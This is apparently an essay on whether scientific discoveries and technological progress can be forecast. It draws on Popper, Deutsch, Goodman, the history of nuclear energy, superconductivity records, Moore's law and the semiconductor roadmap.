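The colleague would have escaped Popper's limit only because someone at GCHQ had already made the discovery, so it was future knowledge only for the academics. An outsider who simulated every scientist in the world could likewise predict humanity's discoveries, but only by reading them off after the simulated scientists had made them. This involves no contradiction, but it doesn't help human forecasters, who have no access to such an outsider and are part of the society whose knowledge they want to predict.

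### How much of history depends on the details

Even if nobody can predict future discoveries, some things about the future may not depend on them. Gordon suggests that Popper could be right that the course of history as a whole is unpredictable, while Marxists could still know one thing about it, that capitalism is doomed. He doesn't believe capitalism is doomed, but he thinks Popper's argument cannot rule it out. He adds that there is an obvious reply on Popper's behalf, which he leaves readers to work out and refute.

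A possible reply is the one that the physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, gives Walker in *Against Bayesianism*. Deutsch says that nobody can know which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge. Even a prediction of Mars's orbit will be correct only if nothing intervenes. So a Marxist who predicts the end of capitalism cannot rule out that someone will discover how to save it.

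That is a good reason not to be certain, but astronomers still predict the orbit of Mars. They assume, on good grounds, that nothing will interfere. Social theorists can also state the conditions their predictions depend on. Macdonald takes an example from G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who defended Marx's theory of history. A meteor that destroyed all human society would not refute the claim that societies tend to develop their productive powers under normal conditions. A theorist who uses this defence has to say in advance what counts as normal, because otherwise any failed prediction can be blamed on abnormal conditions.

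The less a forecast's outcome depends on unknown discoveries, the safer the forecast is from them. A forecast of the number of seventy-year-olds in 2060 is fairly safe, because all of them are already alive. A new drug could raise the number and a new disease could lower it, but most discoveries people might make by then would hardly change it. A forecast of which country will have the strongest army in 2060 is much less safe, because the outcome may depend on who first builds a weapon that nobody has thought of yet.

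Many forecasts depend on some details of a future discovery but not others. If somebody finds a room-temperature superconductor, the manager of a power grid may not care which elements it contains. But the manager will care whether it is brittle, whether it can carry large currents and what it costs, all of which depend on which material is found.

### Nuclear energy from 1900 to 1933

Deutsch's main example of an unpredictable discovery is nuclear energy. He tells Walker that someone in 1900 who tried to forecast energy production would not have included it, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know it could be a source of energy. He adds that no one could have predicted this discovery, since predicting it would have amounted to having made it already, which is a contradiction.

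People began to discuss the possibility only a few years later.

| Date | Who | What they claimed | How much detail they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903 | Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy | Radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much | The size of the store, but no way to release it at will |
| 1904 | Soddy, in a lecture to British military engineers | All heavy atoms probably hold such energy, and whoever learned to control it would have a weapon that could destroy the earth | A use, but no method |
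| 1914 | H. G. Wells, in the novel *The World Set Free* | Scientists learn to trigger radioactivity in 1933, industry uses atomic power from 1953, and armies drop "atomic bombs" | Uses and dates, with a fictional method |
| 1930 | Robert Millikan | It is very unlikely that there is much usable energy in the atom | A denial, with no deadline |
| September 1933 | Rutherford | Anyone who expects power from transforming atoms is talking "moonshine" | A denial, based on the methods he knew |
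| September 1933 | Leo Szilard | If an atom gave off two neutrons after absorbing one, a large enough mass of such atoms could sustain a chain reaction | A mechanism, but not the right element |

Deutsch is probably right about 1900, but not for the reason he gives. If predicting nuclear energy were a contradiction, it would have been just as impossible in 1904, when Soddy was lecturing about its possible uses even though he had no idea how to obtain it. By then physicists had measured the heat that radium gives off and had concluded that atoms contain an enormous store of energy. A forecaster in 1900 lacked this evidence and so had little reason to expect nuclear energy, but could still have guessed at it without contradiction.

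Soddy's claims were close to occurrence predictions. He knew the discovery would have to make atoms release their energy on demand, but he did not know how. Wells, who dedicated his novel to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium*, added dates and consequences. His date of 1933 for the scientific breakthrough was close, since Szilard thought of the chain reaction that year and in 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the decisive evidence that uranium atoms split. But Wells had no theory from which to calculate the date, so he deserves more credit for seeing that such a discovery would matter than for saying when it would come. His bombs were also very different from the real ones, since they went on exploding for days.

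Szilard went much further. He had read Wells's novel, and he thought of the chain reaction after reading a newspaper report of Rutherford's speech. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge and can enter an atomic nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if each neutron released two more, the reaction could keep growing on its own. He applied for a patent in 1934. This is very like MacIntyre's story of the wheel, because Szilard had done much of the inventing by describing the mechanism. But he did not know that uranium was the element he needed, and nobody built a working reactor until 1942.

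Rutherford based his dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" on experiments that used machines to fire charged particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, so the machines consumed far more energy than they released. He was right that this was a hopeless way to generate power, but he wrongly treated the failure of known methods as evidence against methods that nobody had tried.

Rescher uses Millikan's remark that it was "highly improbable that there is any appreciable amount of available subatomic energy" to show how badly even the best-qualified people forecast science. He says that Millikan was writing shortly after Soddy had speculated about atomic bombs in *Science and Life*, which Rescher dates to 1950. That date must be a mistake, because the United States had already dropped two atomic bombs on Japan by then. Soddy's book came out in 1920, and Millikan made his remark in 1930.

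With the dates corrected, the case supports Rescher less neatly than he suggests. Millikan was badly wrong, but Soddy, also a Nobel laureate, was right about whether it would happen. A politician who consulted both in 1930 could not easily have chosen between them. Soddy could point to the amount of energy stored in the atom, and Millikan to the lack of any known way to release it. Both kinds of evidence were relevant. Popper's argument could not have helped the politician decide who was right, because neither man claimed to know what the missing discovery was.

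Deutsch makes a stronger case when he describes what a forecaster in 1900 would have done with a correct occurrence prediction. Suppose the forecaster had magically learned that nuclear power would exist by the middle of the century. They might have concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. They could not have foreseen the environmental movement that, as Deutsch puts it, would stigmatise nuclear energy. Nor could they have known how expensive the power stations would be, since that depended on how reactors work.

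## Predicting from an explanation and predicting from a trend

Deutsch thinks that nobody in 1900 could have predicted nuclear energy, but he accepts predictions of Mars's orbit because astronomers can explain why Mars moves as it does. Many forecasts of discoveries have no such explanation behind them, only a record of progress and an expectation that it will continue.

The astronomer Edmond Halley made both kinds of prediction. In 1705 he argued that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body in a long, narrow orbit around the sun, and that it would return in about 1758. This was an *explanatory prediction*, one derived from a theory of why the result should follow and under what conditions. Twelve years earlier, Halley had used records of births and deaths in the city of Breslau to estimate how many people of each age would die in a year. He assumed that the pattern would continue,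 and worked out fair prices for annuities, contracts that pay someone a yearly sum for life. This was *trend extrapolation*, which continues a measured series without a theory of what produces it.

Someone who knew only the dates of the comet's last three appearances, 76 and 75 years apart, could also have guessed that it would return in 1757 or 1758, but could not have worked out from those dates that it would be delayed. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity implied that the giant planets would disturb the comet's orbit. Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues calculated that Jupiter and Saturn would delay the comet, so that it would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759. It did so on 13 March, only about a month earlier than they had predicted.

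### Laws and trends

Popper accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A law applies wherever and whenever its conditions are met. A trend is a run of events in one place and period, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, which may be unknown.

Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes Karl Popper's example of reasoning from a law. Threads of a certain structure break under any weight above one pound. Someone has hung a two-pound weight on such a thread, so it will break. The same law implies that the thread would have survived half a pound. A record of broken threads that left out the weights would not show this.

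Popper's example of a trend comes from Marx, who claimed that societies accumulate more and more means of production, such as factories and machines. Popper replied that we should hardly expect this to continue if the population were shrinking rapidly. A graph of the number of factories does not show that the rise depends on the number of people. Popper therefore advised investigators to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear, and complained that historicists could not imagine any.

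Most scientific predictions have the form "if X happens, Y will happen". Astronomers can leave out the "if" when they predict an eclipse because they know that the conditions hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought such unconditional predictions were possible only in systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, which describes the solar system but not modern society. The encyclopedia concludes that no prediction, conditional or unconditional, can be based on a trend.

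That conclusion is too strong, because Popper himself accepted that some trends can be explained. If we know which conditions sustain a trend, we can predict that it will continue while they last. Astronomers, for example, know what could upset their prediction of an eclipse, such as a large passing body, and they can look for it. Someone who extrapolates a trend without an explanation doesn't know what to look for.

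### Predicting without explaining

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form: in both, one deduces an event from laws and initial conditions, as in Popper's example of the thread. The deduction explains the event if it has already happened and predicts it if it has not. This *symmetry thesis* implies that every adequate prediction could later serve as an explanation, and every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. Critics have a standard counterexample to each half.

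A sharp fall in a barometer's reading is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not explain the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Sailors can use the barometer without knowing this, but knowing it helps them tell when the sign will fail. If someone puts a barometer in a sealed jar and pumps out the air, the reading falls and no storm follows.

A forecaster of discoveries may rely on a similar sign. Suppose that in several fields the number of published papers surged shortly before a breakthrough, because researchers had found something promising. If a government then starts paying researchers for each paper they publish, the number of papers may surge even though no breakthrough is near.

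The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the other half of the thesis in 1959, using the theory of evolution. Biologists can explain how elephants came to have trunks, but nobody could have predicted the trunk from the theory and the animals alive sixty million years ago, because it depended on mutations and climate changes that no one could have foreseen. Hempel replied that such explanations are incomplete, since they show why a trunk could be useful enough to spread once it had begun to develop, but not why it had to appear.

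Hempel may be right about what a complete explanation requires, but historians of science rarely have one. They can explain convincingly why a discovery came when it did by pointing to a new instrument or a lucky accident, but that doesn't mean they can predict when the next one will come.

### Goodman's "grue"

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the rule "what has held in every case so far will hold in the next" does not give a definite prediction. The rule therefore cannot take the place of an explanation.

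Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and first examined before a certain date, or is blue and not examined before then. If that date is the start of 2041, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we project "green", we expect an emerald first examined in 2041 to be green, but if we project "grue", we expect it to be blue. Under the simple rule, the same emeralds support both predictions equally well. The problem doesn't require any emerald to change colour, since those first examined in 2041 could have been blue all along.

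Goodman used a companion word, "bleen", to answer the objection that "grue" is artificial and has a date hidden in its definition. "Bleen" applies to anything that is blue and first examined before 2041, or green and not examined before then. People who had grown up using "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and first examined before 2041, or bleen and not examined before then", so to them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition.

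Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used successfully in past predictions. This favors "green" over "grue", which has no such record. But it is little help with a newly invented measure of progress, which has no record either, and it doesn't explain why a word's past use should make new predictions with it more likely to come true.

An explanation helps more than a trend. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb red and violet light, and this process does not depend on when someone first looks at the stone. A sceptic could invent a grue-like version of the laws of chemistry too, so the explanation does not completely solve Goodman's problem. But it connects the colour of emeralds to many other things that chemists have tested, and the sceptic would have to alter all of them.

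Something close to Goodman's case happened in 1999. A *Book Review* of Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) gives his example of someone who has seen every year of her life begin with the digits 19. By 31 December 1999 the pattern had held for 36,524 days, but nobody expected it to hold the next day, because people understood how a calendar works and knew when the pattern would end.

### Which curve, which axis, which start date

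Extending a graph raises a version of the same problem. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 could count cells that divide every hour, in which case the next number is 32. It could also count the regions of a circle cut by straight lines joining every pair of points marked on it, with no three lines crossing at the same spot inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six give 31. Ten points give 256 regions, whereas doubling would give 512.

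In general, if a curve f(x) passes through the observed points x₁ to xₙ, so does

g(x) = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂) … (x − xₙ)

for any value of c, because the added part is zero at each of those points. Elsewhere g can be as far from f as one likes. A forecaster will naturally choose the simpler curve, but which curve looks simple depends partly on the axes. Steady percentage growth curves upwards on ordinary graph paper and becomes a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic, so that each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same amount.

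The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure shows how much these choices matter. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in mercury in 1911. The record was about 4 kelvins that year, 23 in 1973, 35 in 1986, 133 in 1993 and 151 in 2026. The table gives the year in which the record would reach room temperature (293 kelvins) if it kept growing from 2026 at its average rate since each starting date.

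| Starting date | Same number of degrees each year | Same percentage each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1911 | 2137 | 2047 |
| 1973 | 2085 | 2045 |
| 1986 | 2075 | 2044 |
| 1993 | 2286 | 2198 |

The same history thus gives dates from 2044 to 2286. An optimist can start in 1986 because physicists found the cuprates that year, and a pessimist can start in 1993 because the cuprates had yielded their easy gains by then. Both reasons are sensible, and both are small pieces of explanation that can't be read from the numbers.

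The forecaster also has to choose the horizontal axis. If progress comes from testing new compounds, the record should perhaps be plotted against the number of compounds tested rather than the date. A cut in research budgets would then delay every date in the table. Even a better-fitting curve would not show whether there is a ceiling at 160 kelvins, because every measurement so far is below it.

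### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy more strictly than Popper does. He calls a forecast a *prediction* if it follows from a good explanation, and a *prophecy* if it claims to know what nobody can yet know. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary, which means that nobody can change any part of it and still account for what it explains.

The *Book Review* gives his example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this theory, but it isn't worth testing because it doesn't explain why grass would work or why the dose should be one kilogram rather than two. By contrast, the tilt of the earth's axis explains the seasons. It also implies that the northern and southern hemispheres have opposite seasons, and nobody could reject that implication while keeping the tilt as the explanation.

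A prediction from a good explanation is still uncertain. Deutsch tells Walker that even legitimate predictions are conjectures, and that people should act on them because the rival explanations have failed under criticism.

Deutsch's favourite example is from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when geographers did not know whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne argued that there are more icebergs in the far south than in the far north, that icebergs break off glaciers, and that glaciers form on land, so there must be a continent near the South Pole. Deutsch says he has not checked the claim about the number of icebergs. But the continent is there, and the argument did not depend on how often explorers had found land elsewhere.

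Verne's reasoning worked because the continent already existed and was producing icebergs. An astronomer can likewise infer an unseen planet from its pull on another planet. A superconductor that nobody has made produces no effects from which a forecaster could infer it. This method therefore suits discoveries of things that already exist much better than inventions.

A forecast can also succeed when its explanation is wrong. Deutsch praises the book *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* for its explanatory arguments and says it was only five years out, though the Soviet Union was not dissolved until 1991. Its author, Andrei Amalrik, saw how brittle the state was and expected its nationalities to break away. But he also expected a war with China to cause the collapse, and there was no such war.

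### Putting a probability on it

In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes Deutsch as denying that a good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome that new knowledge will affect. On this view, saying only that a discovery has a 30 per cent chance is still prophecy.

Deutsch accepts probabilities that come from a physical process we understand. Shuffling a pack of cards makes each order about equally likely, so a player can calculate the chance of drawing an ace. He says astronomers can also calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the earth in the next thousand years, but they can't do this for objects from elsewhere in space whose numbers and paths they don't know. He therefore rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century.

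Deutsch's reason is clearest in his reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls are white and harmless, but a black one would destroy civilisation, so if people keep drawing they will eventually pick it. Deutsch objects that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge gained from one discovery can protect people from the dangers of another. If he is right, nobody can calculate the odds of the next draw by counting earlier draws. But the objection shows only that the odds change, and some discoveries could just as well make earlier, harmless ones dangerous.

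Base rates, the frequencies of an event in similar past cases, are a harder test for his view. In 1762 the Society for Equitable Assurances in London began to sell life insurance at prices calculated from tables of deaths. Doctors would not accept for another century that germs cause disease, so the society had no good explanation of most deaths. Its early tables overstated the death rate, which gave it a comfortable margin, but they were good enough to build a business that lasted more than two hundred years.

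Deutsch might answer that the society did have a kind of explanation, namely that human bodies are much alike and living conditions in England were changing slowly. That is true, but if so little counts as an explanation, a forecaster can usually supply one for a trend in technology too. If Deutsch requires more, he has to reject predictions that plainly worked.

His argument is stronger over long periods. In Halley's table, about half the one-year-olds were dead by their mid-thirties. Anyone who had used the table to predict deaths in the twentieth century would have been badly wrong, because people had by then learned about clean water, vaccines and antibiotics. Base rates can work without an explanation as long as new knowledge doesn't change them.

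Deutsch also says that it is not rational to base decisions on what *might* be true rather than on what looks true. His example is that he won't step into motorway traffic just because he might be wrong that a car would hit him. But people insure their houses even though the best account of the coming year is that the house won't burn down. They need some idea of how likely a fire is, even if nobody can explain the local rate of fires. A government deciding how much to spend on a vaccine that may never work is in the same position.

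### The cure for ageing

*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes *The Beginning of Infinity*, where Deutsch predicts a cure for both disease and ageing "within the next few lifetimes". The essay says this is hard to reconcile with his attacks on forecasting, and suggests that he objects most loudly to pessimistic predictions.

When Walker raised the passage, Deutsch could not recall his exact words. He said that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have written it. He would defend "I expect this to happen" only as a description of his personal conjecture. By that standard the passage is a prophecy, because "the next few lifetimes" is a loose deadline.

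Saying "I expect" instead of making an outright prediction does not achieve much. If Deutsch's expectation would lead him to spend money on research into ageing rather than on nursing homes, he is using it as a prediction. If it would not affect what he does, readers seem to have little reason to care about it.

He also gives a reason, which he describes as an explanation in a negative form. No known law of physics or biology limits the human lifespan. Most microorganisms have no fixed lifespan, and the processes that kill people are physical faults that could be reversed with enough knowledge. He adds that someone may still discover a deep reason why people can't avoid ageing.

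*The Beginning of Infinity* gives a general argument for this. Suppose nobody could ever bring about a certain physical change, whatever they knew. That would be a regularity in nature, and its explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. So anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable with the right knowledge. Someone might doubt that every regularity has an explanation, but even if the argument works, it proves only that the knowledge could exist, not that anyone will acquire it, let alone by a given date.

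The date in Deutsch's prediction fails his own test. His reasoning would be just as good if he had written "the next few hundred lifetimes" instead of "the next few lifetimes". The date is as easy to vary as the dose of grass in his example, though his argument that a cure is possible may be hard to vary.

### When nobody knows of an obstacle

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence, similarly moves from what is possible to what will happen. A *Book Review* of it quotes their view that one relatively easy kind of forecast is to notice that something looks possible under the laws of physics and expect that somebody will eventually do it.

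The absence of known obstacles is stronger evidence that none exist when people have looked harder for them. Suppose a forecaster starts by giving a fatal obstacle a 50 per cent chance of existing. If researchers have found none, but would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding one that existed, the forecaster should lower that probability to about 17 per cent. If they would have had only a 10 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 47 per cent. A field that has barely begun will have few known obstacles because nobody has got far enough to meet them.

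An *existence proof*, a working example that shows a result is physically possible, is much better evidence. Birds showed that things heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Deutsch's microorganisms are a weaker example, because a single cell that divides in two does not have to keep a heart and brain working for centuries.

Even a perfect existence proof is only part of an explanatory prediction. The forecaster also needs reasons to think that people will keep looking, that their methods can find the answer, and that they will find it by the deadline. Birds were as good a proof in 1500 as in 1900 that heavier-than-air flight was possible. But by 1900 inventors also had light petrol engines and Otto Lilienthal's measurements of the lift on curved wings, which were reasons to expect an aeroplane soon.

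One could try to fill this gap with the history of science. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the companion website for *If Anyone Builds It*, recalls that the vitalists thought physics and chemistry could never explain life, and concludes that research can handle deep puzzles that once looked unknowable. This is a fair answer to someone who claims that a present mystery can never be solved. As a forecast, though, it extrapolates from past successes, and people tend to remember solved mysteries better than those still open after centuries.

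### Predicting the end without the path

Some forecasters can predict where a process will end even though they cannot predict its steps. If this were generally possible for research, a forecaster could predict a discovery without knowing how anyone would make it.

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. We can't predict which numbers will win a lottery, but we can safely predict that a particular ticket will lose. We also can't predict where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube is dropped into hot water, but we can predict that the ice will melt.

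In both cases an explanation lets us predict the outcome without knowing the details. If players choose six numbers from 59, there are about 45 million possible tickets, and each is equally likely to win a fair draw. The ice melts because heat spreads from hot things to cold ones, and nearly all the ways the molecules could share the energy leave no ice. A physicist can also calculate the final temperature. If 20 grams of ice at 0 °C go into 200 grams of water at 80 °C, and no heat escapes, the water ends up at about 65 °C whatever path each molecule takes.

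Not knowing the steps does not by itself make the outcome predictable. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how a tiny error in the ball's position grows as it bounces between round bumpers. With realistic sizes, each collision makes the error five times larger. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres after twelve collisions, enough to make the ball miss the next bumper. Although nobody can predict the score, the slope of the table lets us predict that the ball will end up at the bottom.

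Predicting who will win a chess game depends on a different kind of explanation. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says he can't predict the moves of either Garry Kasparov or some other grandmaster. When he calls Kasparov the better player, he means that he expects their game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He likewise expects a friend who knows the city to get him to the airport, though he can't predict the turns.

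To predict where the friend will end up, Yudkowsky has to know what the friend wants and that the friend is a competent driver who knows the way. He doesn't need a map or even the starting point. The explanation is that a capable person trying to reach a goal will correct for whatever gets in the way. If one road is closed, the friend will take another, so the destination is easier to predict than the turns.

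There is also a plainer reason to bet on the stronger player, which is that such players have usually won before. Chess ratings summarise these results. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 points and a grandmaster at about 2,500. A gap of 1,000 points gives an expected score of 0.997. Someone could make this prediction from the ratings alone, without knowing that chess players try to checkmate the king.

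The explanation becomes useful when the conditions change. The same post estimates that AlphaZero without its queen would play like someone rated about 1,500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. That estimate is inferred from the rating value of a pawn rather than from a match, and the conversion may be poor for so large a handicap. Still, greater skill wins only from positions where it can make up for the disadvantage, and no amount of skill can force a win with a lone king.

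### Why research is not like a drive to the airport

The passenger knows that the airport exists and that roads lead to it. Someone who forecasts a room-temperature superconductor doesn't know whether any compound can be one. Physicists know of no law that forbids such a material, but they have looked for one for decades without finding out whether it is possible. Their skill and determination are a good reason to expect a discovery only if there is such a compound to find.

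Time matters as well. A chess game lasts a few hours, and the passenger knows roughly how long the drive takes, but a research programme with a reachable goal and competent people may still need two centuries.

The evolution of bacteria is a closer analogy. When doctors begin to use a new antibiotic widely, biologists can predict that some bacteria will become resistant, even if nobody can describe the mutation responsible. Bacteria exist in enormous numbers and mutate constantly, and any that survive the drug leave more descendants. This is an occurrence prediction based on a good explanation, and it has come true for one antibiotic after another.

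But the prediction has not come true for every kind of bacterium. Doctors still treat strep throat with penicillin because, after some eighty years of exposure, the bacteria that cause it have not become resistant as many others have. Selection for resistance has been strong, and an enormous number of these bacteria have had the chance to mutate. Either no suitable mutation arises easily, or those that do harm the bacteria too much.

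In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the chess case to machines much more intelligent than people. They argue that nobody could predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish without playing at least as well as it does, but that anyone can predict losing to it. In the same way, the smarter an AI is, the harder it should be to predict what it will do and the easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

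This inference needs the same conditions as the one about the drive to the airport. Programmers gave Stockfish its goal, so its opponents know what it is trying to do. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page of the same website, stresses that two equally capable minds may pursue very different ends. A forecaster who doesn't know an AI's goal can predict only that it will probably succeed at something. If people gave such a machine the goal of finding a room-temperature superconductor, its intelligence would be a reason to expect an answer sooner than from human chemists, though the answer might be that no such material exists.

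## Why technology trends can hold while the inventions behind them are unforeseen

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, and in 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. The trend, known as *Moore's law*, held roughly true for decades, although nobody in 1975 could have described most of the inventions that kept it going. Someone who extended the trend at that time would have been roughly right, even though the prediction depended on many inventions that had not yet been made.

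### Many small gains or one large one

Suppose the engineers at a chip company try 200 separate improvements every year. Each has a 10 per cent chance of working, and each one that works cuts the cost of a transistor by 2 per cent. Nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, but on average 20 will. If the successes are independent, there will be between 12 and 28 of them in about 95 years out of 100, and in those years the cost will fall by between 22 and 43 per cent.

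Now suppose that all progress depends on one idea, which has a 10 per cent chance of working each year. The average wait is ten years, but there is a 35 per cent chance that ten years will pass without any progress. Until the idea works, the trend line is flat and provides no basis for predicting later progress.

The first company's progress is regular only because no single improvement matters much and the failures are unrelated. If one of the 200 projects were worth more than all the others together, its success or failure would decide the result. If all 200 depended on the same budget or ran into the same physical limit, they could all fail at once.

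The gains from separate inventions also have to add up. A better lens and a better insulator can both make the same chip cheaper, but the critical temperatures of two superconductors don't add. If one chemist finds a material that superconducts at 90 kelvins and another finds one that does so at 100, the record is 100 kelvins.

Records of this kind quickly become rarer. If chemists test compounds at random from an unchanging range, the chance that the nth compound sets a new record is 1/n. The first 1,000 compounds would produce about seven or eight records, and the next 9,000 would add only two or three. To set records more often, chemists need a new family of compounds or a new way of treating the old ones.

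### The red cells on the roadmap

The American chip industry began publishing a shared research plan in 1992, and companies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) looks 15 years ahead. *Future roadblocks and solutions in silicon technology as outlined by the ITRS* (Arden, 2003) reports that more than 800 experts worked on the roadmap. They started from Moore's law and asked what the industry would have to be able to do to stay on it.

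The roadmap coloured a target red if nobody knew a way to meet it in a factory. A red cell was close to an occurrence prediction because it gave a date and a level of performance but no method. In 2001, most of the red areas began within five years. The roadmap called this barrier the "Red Brick Wall" and warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat all its numbers as sure to come true.

Arden describes many of the targets in the 2001 edition, though not all of those below were red. The outcomes are mixed.

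| Target or expectation | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 2007, an insulating layer under the transistor's gate equivalent to 0.6–1.1 nanometres of silicon oxide | Intel introduced a hafnium-based insulator in 2007, equivalent to about 1 nanometre | Met |
| By 2016, lines in memory chips with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 22 nanometres | Manufacturers had reached about 20 nanometres | Met |
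| Double-gate transistors, perhaps as early as 2007 | Intel began selling chips with a related design, fin-shaped transistors, in 2012 | Late |
| By 2010, insulation between wires with an effective dielectric constant of 2.1 (lower values let signals travel faster) | Later editions postponed the target, and chips still had higher values years afterwards | Late |
| By 2016, processor gates 9 nanometres long | Gates were still roughly 20 nanometres long | Missed |
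| Printing circuits with light of 157 nanometres, through calcium fluoride lenses | Intel dropped the plan in 2003, and the industry got finer detail from 193-nanometre light by putting water under the lens | Abandoned |
| By 2014, silicon wafers 450 millimetres across | The industry gave up the project and stayed with 300 millimetres | Abandoned |

The insulating layer under a transistor's gate is the best example of a missing material being found on time. Arden marks a "red wall" across the targets for this layer because silicon oxide leaks too much current when it is only a few atoms thick. He mentions aluminium and hafnium compounds as possible replacements, so engineers had some idea of where to look.

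The number of transistors on a chip kept rising despite these failures. When engineers could not shorten the gate as planned, they packed transistors closer together and changed their shape. When 157-nanometre light proved too difficult to use, they improved the method they already had. In 2001, it was much safer to predict that chips would keep getting denser than to predict how engineers would make them denser.

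Companies also used the roadmap to plan. A lens maker could see when its customers would need better lenses and plan to have them ready. The prediction thus helped to make itself come true, as in Popper's Oedipus effect. This makes Moore's law weaker evidence that progress is naturally regular, because thousands of people were using the trend line as a timetable.

### More researchers for each doubling

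The industry also had to put in more and more effort to keep up with the trend. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier version of the study, reports this as a decline of about 6.8 per cent a year in what each researcher achieves. At that rate, an eighteenfold decline takes about 42 years.

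A rough calculation shows how much the trend depended on this growing effort. Suppose that each doubling took two years, that the work needed for a doubling rose steadily to 18 times its original level over 42 years, and that twice as many researchers could do the work in half the time. The 21 doublings in that period would have made chips about two million times denser. If the number of researchers had stayed at its early-1970s level, the industry would have completed only about ten doublings, making chips about a thousand times denser.

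Companies could afford the extra researchers because cheaper chips brought in more customers. The roadmap assumed that each year the cost of each function on a chip would fall by about 25 per cent and the market would grow by about 17 per cent. So a forecaster who extended Moore's law was also assuming, perhaps without knowing it, that sales would keep growing fast enough to pay for the research.

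Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as it was, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes more people than the first. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", since it is unclear why each doubling should count as the same amount of progress. But it makes no difference to a forecaster, because whatever we call the change, the doublings would have slowed down if the number of researchers had stopped growing.

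Bloom and colleagues report falling research productivity in every industry, product and group of firms they examined, not just for Moore's law. They attribute steady exponential growth to large increases in research effort, which have offset the decline. A graph that plots progress only against the date does not show that the trend depends on this rising effort.

### Testing the trends on the past

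In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described how the cost of building aeroplanes fell as factories gained experience. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he considered only better manufacture of a fixed design, not new designs. Others later extended his idea to technology in general. *Wright's law* makes cost depend on x, the total number of units made so far, while the general form of Moore's law makes it depend only on the time t:

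Wright: cost = B · x^(−w)

Moore: cost = B · e^(−mt)

Here B, w and m are constants that the forecaster estimates from past data.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws and four others by hindcasting. They collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. For each starting year, they fitted each law to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and measured the errors.

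Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio of the forecast cost to the true cost. The square root of this error typically grew by about 0.025 with each extra year forecast ahead. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One formula, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

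Wright's law and Moore's law performed alike because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 20 per cent each time the total number made doubles, and the total doubles every three years. The cost then falls by about 7 per cent a year, so both laws fit equally well. If yearly sales level off, the next three doublings will take about four, nine and seventeen years. Under Wright's law the fall in cost would then slow down, whereas under Moore's law it would continue at about 7 per cent a year.

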